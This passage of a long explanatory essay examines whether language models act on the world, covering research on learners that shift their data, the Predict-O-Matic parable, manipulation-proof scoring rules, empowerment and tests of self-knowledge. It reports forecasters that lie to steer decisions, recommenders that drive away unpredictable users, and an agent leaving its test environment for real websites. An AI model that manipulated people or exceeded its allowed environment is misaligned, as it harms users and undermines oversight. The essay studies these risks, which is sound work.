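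Krueger and colleagues suspected two mechanisms and tested each separately. The first is that the outer algorithm optimises over a longer period than the learner does. When they replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximised total reward over an interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. The second, which needs no outer algorithm, is a confusion between correlation and effect. Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward for each action, makes agents repeat their previous action most of the time. An agent therefore mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for −0.5, which can make cooperating look as good as defecting. In this respect the agent is like the model that treats its own choice of box as evidence of where the prize is. Q-learning agents mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs,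 but only when the researchers chose the starting state and planted one memory of defecting. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect. With context swapping, agents did not mostly cooperate in any run.

The last experiment simulates a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Showing an article always increases that user type's interest in the topic. It also makes users of that type more or less likely to return, depending on how much they liked the article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. It can become more accurate by learning users' tastes, by changing them, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

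The researchers built some drift into the simulation and measured whether population-based training increased it, in 20 trials with 20 learners each. Population-based training made accuracy rise faster, the mix of users change faster, and users' interests change faster and by more in total. At the same accuracy, it produced more drift than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was below. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift here, and it slowed learning when the researchers used it without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the copies of the site drifting apart, so that behaviour that suits one may not suit the next.

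| Experiment | Ordinary training | With population-based training | With context swapping as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random numbers | Honest predictions | Often predicts above 0.5 | Close to ordinary training |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defects, as intended | Often cooperates | Close to ordinary training, with some exceptions |
| News site | Some drift | Faster drift, and more of it in users' interests | No clear improvement |

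These results are good evidence that an outer layer of selection can reward a learner for changing its data when the loss is unchanged. They are much weaker evidence of how strong the effect would be in a language model. The learners in the two small tests had one or two adjustable numbers, the benefit of cheating was large, and selection happened every few steps. A company that compares models a few times a year applies far less selection pressure.

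The web also resembles context swapping in that most developers train on the same public pages. If one company's model made those pages easier to predict, its rivals' next models would benefit too, which would weaken any selection between companies for making text predictable. This doesn't apply to a company's private conversations with its users, because its rivals can't train on them.

### Running the test on language models

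*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a November 2023 post by one of the researchers behind the 2020 paper, proposed applying that paper's prisoner's dilemma to language models. This is difficult because the test evaluates training algorithms, and a pretrained model has already finished training. A tester could explain the game in a prompt, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. Or the tester could fine-tune the model with rewards for the current round only and see whether it still cooperates with its future self. According to the post, cooperation in that case would be fairly strong evidence that the system is malign, and it should not be deployed until somebody has investigated.

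That inference seems too quick, because people cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas and have written a great deal about it. A network that imitates them might cooperate without any interest in its own future. In the comments, the researcher suggested running the test on material far from the training data, perhaps in an invented language, where imitation would not explain the result. The post also warns that a capable model may have read about the test. It reports no experiments, and nobody seems to have published results from the test since.

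Another test would compare the probabilities a model gives to rare words that usually precede very predictable text, such as the opening of a standard legal notice, with how often those words occur. If pretraining rewarded making later text easier to predict, these probabilities should be too high. The gradient objection implies no such bias beyond ordinary errors.

### Predict-O-Matic

The gradient objection does not rule out a model that ends up making prophecies come true. Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about whether a machine that can predict almost anything would choose self-fulfilling prophecies. In a later discussion, Demski described someone who often does what the machine predicts, if they can see how. At first the machine predicts this person as it would anyone. Hearing the predictions makes the person's behaviour a little more regular, the machine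 learns the new pattern, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. The predictions that work best as suggestions last. The machine and the person together carry out something like a search for self-fulfilling prophecies, although no part of the machine is searching for them.

Kulveit's mathematical explanation spreads by the same process, but only Demski's example includes a reason for behaviour to become more predictable. One person keeps hearing predictions about herself and following them. Someone who asked for ideas and liked novelty might become less predictable.

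Demski adds that a machine which learns how people respond may skip to the end of this process. Suppose a woman asks every morning whether she will go running, and the records include the machine's answers. If it says yes, she goes nine times in ten, and if it says no, she stays at home nine times in ten. To be accurate, the machine has to account for the effect of its answer on her, but "yes" and "no" are then equally accurate, so some incidental feature of the machine will determine which it says. If it usually says yes because most people in its training data exercised, it will have turned her into a runner even though no training signal favoured running.

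### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson's proposal deals with systems that people ask for advice. A *proper scoring rule*, such as the pretraining loss, grades forecasts so that a forecaster who can't affect the outcome does best by reporting what it believes. But all such rules give better average scores when the outcome is closer to certain, so a forecaster whose advice affects people's choices has a reason to steer them towards predictable ones.

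Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), recast here with a farmer choosing between two kinds of seed. Seed A gives a good harvest half the time and seed B a quarter of the time. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the farmer plants A, and the forecaster's average loss is 0.69. If it is honest about B but says A succeeds only a fifth of the time, the farmer plants B, and the forecaster's average loss is 0.56. The lie improves the forecaster's score and halves the farmer's chance of a good harvest. The forecaster isn't penalized for the false claim about A because the farmer never plants A.

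The remedy is to use at least two forecasters and score each by how much lower its loss is than the average loss of the others. The farmer believes the most favourable forecast for each seed. Suppose both forecasters understate A, so that the farmer plants B and both score zero. If one of them switches to an honest forecast, the farmer plants A, and the honest forecaster has an average loss of 0.69 against the other's 0.92, which gives it a score of +0.22. Exaggerating doesn't improve a forecaster's score either. A forecaster who said that B succeeds nine times in ten would get B planted and then have a loss of 1.75, against 0.56 for an honest rival. Making the harvest more predictable lowers both forecasters' losses equally, so it raises neither score.

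Hudson proves that under this arrangement the farmer always ends up with the preferred seed and every forecaster reports honestly about it. He also proves that any scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike and achieves this must be zero-sum in this way, which suggests that developers won't get the right incentive by luck. When there are many options, a decision-maker can have the forecasters repeatedly compare halves of the list.

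He tested the idea in a small simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately ran the gradient through the effect of each forecast on the decision. Without the remedy, the model became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took and less accurate about the rest, and the decision-maker's benefit levelled off early. With the remedy, accuracy and benefit both kept rising. In a model that had already learned to manipulate, zero-sum training between two differing predictions from the same network removed more of the manipulation than cutting the gradient through the decision. The networks are again tiny, and the proofs assume all the forecasters know the true probabilities.

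That assumption would matter if a developer tried to adapt the idea to the slow loop by scoring each model on how much better it predicts later text than its rivals do. Making text equally easier for every model to predict would then bring no reward. But text in one model's style is probably easier for its successor to predict than for a rival's successor, so this scoring might still reward a model for filling the web with its own style.

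### The dark room

Critics of active inference have long asked why an organism that minimises prediction error doesn't find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing there would surprise it.

The main reply is that surprise depends on what the organism expects, and no animal expects to sit in the dark without food. For the body with the narrow prior for 37 degrees, a cold room that lowers the receptors' reading to 33 raises the surprise of that signal from 0.92 to 8.84, however predictable the light and sound are. Hunger signals also become more surprising the longer the animal stays, because its prior preferences concern food as well as temperature.

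Defenders also point out that expected free energy favours plans that reduce uncertainty, so an agent in an unfamiliar room would look around. This reply is weaker than the one based on preferences, because an agent that knew both the room and the outside world thoroughly would have nothing to learn by leaving. Kulveit, too, told Filan that a system without preferences would explore only a little, to understand where its inputs come from.

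A language model that has only been pretrained has no narrow prior to defend, so the reply from preferences doesn't apply to it. If training did reward such a model for lowering its loss by acting, nothing would keep it out of the dark room. Fine-tuning adds weak preferences, and these would determine what the model pulled the world towards. Kulveit suggested that a loop in which models pull text towards the beliefs that fine-tuning has fixed in them is a slightly more formal version of a common worry about bias, that chatbots will impose their creators' politics on society.

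### Predictable by what standard

For a language model, the dark room would have to be a kind of text, perhaps a page that repeats one word a thousand times. Suppose a model gives each word on an ordinary page a probability of about 0.1, so that a thousand words have a total surprise of about 2,300. On the repetitive page, the first ten words might have a surprise of 5 each and the rest 0.01, for a total of about 60. The model therefore gives the repetitive page a far higher probability than any particular ordinary page. But there are so many ordinary pages that a model sampling from its own probabilities will almost always write one of those. Software that strongly favours the most likely token removes this protection against repetitive text.

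The most predictable web for a language model depends on whether the model is retrained. If its weights are fixed, the most predictable web resembles the human text it was trained on, with the usual proportions of arguments, jokes and misspellings. If everybody suddenly wrote in short, uniform sentences, the model would at first predict them badly. A pull towards its existing expectations would therefore tend to keep language as it was when the training data ended. If developers keep retraining the model on whatever people write next, the most predictable web is the simplest one, since a retrained model can learn any regularity. Kulveit's picture of a model that pulls the world towards its predictions suits a model with fixed weights, while the fear of a duller and narrower world applies only to repeated retraining.

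Hudson cites a darker version of that fear, that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". A model with fixed expectations from human text has no preference for dead people, since it expects living people who keep writing. The pretraining loss is an average over tokens that exist, so someone who stops writing contributes nothing to it. The loss would still fall if the people who stopped were those whose writing was hardest to predict, much as Krueger and colleagues' news site could gain accuracy by losing its most unpredictable users. Pretraining would not reward a model for driving those people away, but a company would if it chose between its models by their loss on next year's text.

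## Tests of agency and self-knowledge

Nobody has reported a language model that learned from ordinary training to make the world more predictable, so classifying current models requires measuring something else. Researchers have tried measuring how much a system's outputs control what it observes next, and how much it knows about its own behaviour. Kulveit and colleagues link the two by forecasting that models will become more self-aware as the loop between acting and perceiving tightens.

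### Beliefs, desires and a maze

Friston helped to develop the most direct test in active inference's own terms. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, a paper subtitled "A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?", borrow an idea from psychiatry, where researchers build a model that reproduces a patient's symptoms and then ask which of its settings explain them. They want to do the same for agency. They think the AI industry's usual standard, autonomy in pursuing goals, is too crude, since a robot may manage alone on a factory floor and be helpless in a crowded street. In its place they put three criteria drawn from the philosopher Donald Davidson:

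- **Intentionality:** the system acts on its own beliefs and desires.
- **Rationality:** its actions follow, logically or probabilistically, from its understanding of the world.
- **Explainability:** an observer can trace an action to the beliefs and desires that caused it.

Someone who turns on the light because she wants to eat and believes that the fridge is in the kitchen meets all three. An active inference agent does too. Its beliefs about hidden states serve as beliefs, its prior preferences serve as desires, and expected free energy combines them into a choice.

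An active inference agent meets the rationality criterion rather too easily. Wilson and colleagues write that when such an agent behaves strangely, the fault is in its beliefs, preferences or model, never in its decision rule. But almost any behaviour is rational given suitable beliefs and preferences, so rationality alone rules out very little. Explainability is the difficult criterion for a language model. An observer can read a hand-built agent's preferences from a table of numbers, but a neural network has no such table. Explainability is an odd condition for agency, though, because a network would become more of an agent whenever researchers invented a better tool for looking inside it.

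In their example, a simulated agent stands at the junction of a T-shaped maze, with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. The agent can go left, go right, or visit a cue that indicates which arm has the cheese. Once it enters an arm it cannot leave, so it sees the same thing from then on, whatever it does. Although the agent plans only one step ahead, it visits the cue first, because expected free energy assigns value to the information there.

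### Calculating empowerment

To score the agent, Wilson and colleagues use *empowerment*, the channel capacity between a system's actions and its later observations. In symbols:

empowerment = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) p(o|a) log₂ [p(o|a) / p(o)]

Here p(a) is the probability that the system chooses action a, p(o|a) is the probability that it then observes o, and p(o) is the probability of o averaged over the system's actions. The sum over every pair of action and observation measures, in bits, how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about what the system will observe.

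If a system's outputs never alter its inputs, its empowerment is 0 bits, because p(o|a) equals p(o) for every action and the logarithm of their ratio is always log₂ 1 = 0. A network in pretraining is an example, since it reads the same next token whatever it predicted.

If a system has two outputs that reliably produce two different inputs, and it chooses each output half the time, each input has an overall probability of 1/2 but a probability of 1 after the output that causes it. Each pair contributes 1/2 × log₂ 2, so the total is 1 bit. If each output produced its usual input only nine times in ten, the total would be 0.53 bits.

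The formula takes the maximum over p(a) so that the score does not depend on how often the system chooses each action. The 2012 paper *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* gives an example with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. An agent that picks among them at random scores about 0.05 nats. The maximum, or channel capacity, is 0.69 nats (1 bit), because the agent has two distinct options.

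In the maze, the score depends on how many of the agent's three actions lead to observations it can tell apart.

| Where the agent is | Distinguishable options | Empowerment | Level of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an arm | 1 | 0 bits | Zero |
| At the start | 2 (an arm, or the cue) | 1 bit | Intermediate |
| At the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits | High |

At the start, going left and going right count as one option, since each leads to cheese or a shock with equal probability. Once the agent has seen the cue, it knows which arm leads to cheese and which to a shock.

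These numbers describe one agent in three places, so the score measures what a situation allows. Wilson and colleagues instead treat the numbers as three kinds of agency, and suggest that agents with low scores need physical constraints while those with high scores respond to social norms and to changes in their preferences. But entering an arm doesn't turn the agent into a different kind of agent, just as a person doesn't lose her agency when her lift stops between floors.

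Wilson and colleagues compute empowerment from what an agent could do if it chose freely. They acknowledge that an agent's preferences narrow its options, as when a footballer in front of an open goal will only shoot. If they counted only what the agent would actually do, an agent that loves cheese would have zero empowerment throughout, because it always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese. This stricter measure also conflicts with active inference's requirement that agents have preferences, because strong preferences remove the control it records.

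For a language model, it is also hard to decide what counts as an observation. Wilson and colleagues found that a standard software version of the maze has 24 distinct observations and that each action leads to its own set of them, so empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. A language model reads every token it writes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its empowerment would be log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits per token, even if nothing outside the context changed. That is about ten times the best score in the maze. The score is meaningful only if it excludes the model's own tokens and counts what people and programs send back.

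The slow loop's empowerment score is small for each page but can add up over many pages. Suppose a model's choice between two phrases changes the chance that a later web page uses one of them from 48 to 52 per cent. A single page carries about a thousandth of a bit about the choice, but 1,000 independent pages carry more than half a bit. An analyst could therefore find real empowerment in the loop even if the model learned nothing about itself, because it couldn't tell which pages it had influenced.

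### Empowerment in language model agents

Wilson and colleagues have applied their method only to the maze agent, which they built by hand. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured a form of empowerment in language models that play text games, browse websites and use customer-service tools. Counting observations fails in these settings because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same situation in different words. Instead, they trained a program to recognise which later observation followed a given moment, once with knowledge of the agent's action and once without. They used the improvement from knowing the action to estimate the agent's influence. Because they use the actions the agent actually takes, their measure is closer to what an agent does than to what it could do.

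In games simple enough for an exact calculation, the estimates ranked situations much as the exact values did. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason in writing before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on a grid of squares with movable boxes, and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In another test the agent had to find a password on a hidden page and log in to a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o with a short memory managed this in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials had an average score of 0.27 bits, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. (True empowerment can't be negative, so the minus sign comes from the approximation.)

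A model can have a fairly high empowerment score while doing its tasks badly. Qwen2.5 did so on tasks in a copy of Reddit, because in 40 per cent of its runs it left the test environment for the real Reddit and other outside sites. In a simulated shop, smaller models invented tool calls, and the variety of error messages they got back raised their scores above those of a larger model. A random-number generator wired to a lamp and a light sensor would also score above zero. Empowerment can show that a tool-using agent's outputs alter its inputs, which answers the simplest version of the claim that language models are passive, but it cannot show that the agent wants anything to happen.

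### Waving at the camera

Kulveit and colleagues make this forecast because a tighter loop would give a model more information about itself and let it observe the results of its actions. They compare this to a person whose usual senses have been replaced with images from dozens of security cameras, and who has to work out which of the figures she is. Knowing her hair colour would help, and she could also wave a hand and see which figure waves.

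Waving works well because it rules out most of the other people quickly. If there are 32 people on the screens and a quarter of them have her hair colour, hair colour leaves eight candidates, including her. If each of the other 31 has a one in ten chance of waving at any given moment, a single wave leaves about three candidates besides her. After three waves at moments she chooses, she is almost certainly the only one left.

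This depends on her choosing the moment, seeing the result at once and remembering what she did. If she received the recordings a year later, shuffled, with no note of when she had waved, she would learn almost nothing from the same gesture. A model that learns from web pages is in roughly that position. The example is a good argument that fast feedback and a record of one's actions matter for locating oneself in a stream of data. But people also use "self-awareness" for other abilities, such as knowing what one would say in some situation, and it isn't obvious that these require a feedback loop.

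### Recognising its own body and its own words

The closest experiment to the cameras uses a mirror. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) put agents run by eight vision-language models (language models that also accept images) into a simulated room. Each agent has a coloured body that it cannot see directly from its first-person view. It has to find an unlabelled mirror, use it to work out its body's colour, and walk to the cube of the same colour.

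Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right cube about 90 per cent of the time, Qwen 3.6 Plus 71 per cent, and Ministral 3 14B about 10 per cent. Looking in the mirror was not enough to succeed, since Gemma4 26B looked before deciding in every episode but succeeded in only 57 per cent. In 62 per cent of episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a colour for its body before any mirror had come into view, so its statements about itself did not reveal much either.

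An agent could solve that room by assuming that any figure in a mirror is itself. A harder version adds one to six other agents, some of which may share its colour, so the agent has to find the reflection that moves when it moves. This is almost exactly Kulveit and colleagues' hand-waving test. Another version removes the mirror, which leaves the agent no evidence of its colour, so this version checks for lucky guesses and can't show whether feedback builds self-knowledge.

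Language models have no bodies, so the equivalent test of self-recognition is whether they recognise their own writing, and the results depend heavily on the test. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models which of ten models had written a text, and they were right about 10 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When asked only whether they had written the text themselves, most scored below 90 per cent. A model that always answered "no" would score 90 per cent if one text in ten were its own. But *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes experiments by Ackerman and colleagues in which the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text across several kinds of task, while the base version did poorly.

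A model may recognize its own text without any sense of having acted. It usually finds its own text probable, so low surprise is a useful clue to authorship, but a stranger's text in a similar style would be equally unsurprising. A better test is whether the model compares what it meant to write with what appeared. Asvin G. and Lindsey ran such a test on the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but they wrote the beginning of its answer ("Haggis is"). The model had to finish the answer and then report whether somebody had supplied its opening words.

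In the five subject areas where short openings reliably triggered detection, the model gave the correct verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the internal activity it had stored while reading the question with activity from a different question, "Describe haggis", that probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. Replacing the activity also made the model disown at least one answer it had written freely in each of eight areas.

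This resembles the brain's copies of its motor commands, because the model seems to store something like an intention and check the text against it, though only when it is about to give a verdict. The evidence comes from one model, and Asvin G. and Lindsey don't know whether the result would hold for an agent whose context is full of files and tool results.

### Predicting its own behaviour

A model might know what it would do in a given situation without recognising its own past actions. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models about the answers they would give to other prompts. In one prompt, the model must give the second character of the reply it would write if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u".

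Models were poor at predicting their own behaviour until the researchers fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of question from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. The researchers then trained a different model on the same examples to test whether the examples alone explained the improvement.

| Model whose behaviour is in question | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
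|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving noticeably after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

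Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the second character. If so, its advantage comes only from being the network whose behaviour it predicts, and it doesn't need to have seen the consequences of anything it did. In fine-tuning, the researchers gave the model facts about itself, which is like telling the person at the cameras her hair colour. This doesn't support the claim about waving.

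The ability is also narrow. Trained models couldn't reliably predict properties of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, and they didn't consistently improve on tests of other kinds of self-knowledge or of coordination with copies of themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure from another study, in which models did only marginally better than chance at predicting which of two equally applicable decision rules they would follow.

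Two tests of self-knowledge gave negative results for models that had no special training to answer the questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' stated judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched the probabilities they gave those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models estimated the temperature at which their own output was sampled no more accurately than they did for other models.

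The failure with temperature is especially relevant to the forecast because temperature is a setting in the software, so the network can't find it by simulating itself. It would have to detect that its own words were more erratic than it had predicted, and a loop makes that kind of learning possible.

Some researchers avoid asking models about themselves, because a model trained on human self-descriptions can imitate them. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested 17 models with games adapted from research on animals. In one game, a model can answer a hard question itself or pass it to a teammate whose ability it has seen, so it does best if it can tell which answers it is unsure of. Models tended to pass the questions they were more uncertain about, even after Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, but the correlations reached only about 0.3 to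 0.5.

The other game puts a model in the position of a lineage. The prompt repeats a question the model has already answered and states that the answer was wrong, but leaves the answer out. To avoid repeating the mistake, the model has to work out what it must have answered. A control prompt states instead that the answer was lost in transmission, to measure how often a change of wording alone changes the answer.

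Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but a model could do this without self-knowledge. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same games, considers whether models instead guess at random, pick an answer they find implausible, or make their choices noisier. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did become less certain in the game, as noisier choices would imply. In Ackerman's final results, only three models, all from OpenAI, changed their answers on both sets of questions in a way these alternatives couldn't explain.

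Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the more ambitious claims about introspection in language models go beyond the evidence. In an earlier experiment, Jack Lindsey added activity representing a concept to Claude models as they ran and asked whether they noticed anything, and they sometimes did. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on four open-weight models and added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards the concept but nobody altered its internal activity. The models often reported an intervention in this condition too, so they seem to detect that something is unusual without identifying its source.

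### Whether anyone has varied the loop

A test of the forecast would need to vary how tight the loop is and then measure self-knowledge, and none of these experiments does this. The closest is Asvin G. and Lindsey's comparison of OLMo 3 32B at four points in its training. At each point, they repeated their test of whether a model is more certain about its own text than about text from other models.

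After pretraining there was again no difference. Fine-tuning on example answers produced a difference, but only for text under the assistant's header. Training on preferences between pairs of answers extended it to text under the user's header and text with no header. Reinforcement learning, the only stage in which the model learned from the results of its own attempts, increased the difference modestly.

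The effect is in the predicted direction, but the sizes of the changes don't fit the prediction, since most of the effect appeared before the model had learned from its own actions. The comparison can't settle the question, because each training stage built on the last, which leaves the effect of reinforcement learning alone unknown, and because greater certainty about one's own text is a fairly limited form of self-awareness.

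A better design would adapt Held and Hein's experiment with kittens. One model would act in an environment and learn from the results, while another would learn from the first model's transcripts, with the same text and the same number of updates. Researchers would then test both on the mirror room, the supplied opening words and the second-chance game. The two models would have to start as different networks, because identical networks that receive identical updates stay identical, whichever one produced the text. Researchers could also train two models that both act but receive the results after different delays. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the acting model should show more self-knowledge than the passive one, and the model with the shorter delay should show more than the one with the longer delay.

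### Four systems compared

Even a perfect score on these tests would not settle the whole dispute. Control and self-knowledge do not show whether a system has anything to lose, and Pezzulo and colleagues think that having something to lose is what makes things matter to an organism. The table therefore lists the two sides' criteria separately. "Acts" means that the system's outputs change something outside it, and "learns" means that those effects change its weights.

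The entries in the last row are the least certain. A lineage of models acts and learns only if successive models count as a single system. It arguably has something at stake, since it ends if nobody trains another model, but so far the developers do all the work of continuing it.

| System | Acts | Perceives the effects | Learns from them | Has preferences | Has something at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
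| Pretrained model, during pretraining | No | No | No | No, its expectations follow the data | No |
| Chat model | Yes, through its users | Partly, when users reply | Not during use, and later only if developers train on the conversations | Weak ones, from fine-tuning | No |
| Tool-using agent | Yes, directly | Yes, usually within seconds | Yes in reinforcement learning, usually not during use | Probably, from reward | No |
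| Lineage retrained on its own effects | Yes, as a series of models | Faintly, months later and without labels | Yes, by fitting the changed text | Mostly those that developers train into each model | Not in any way that it acts to protect |
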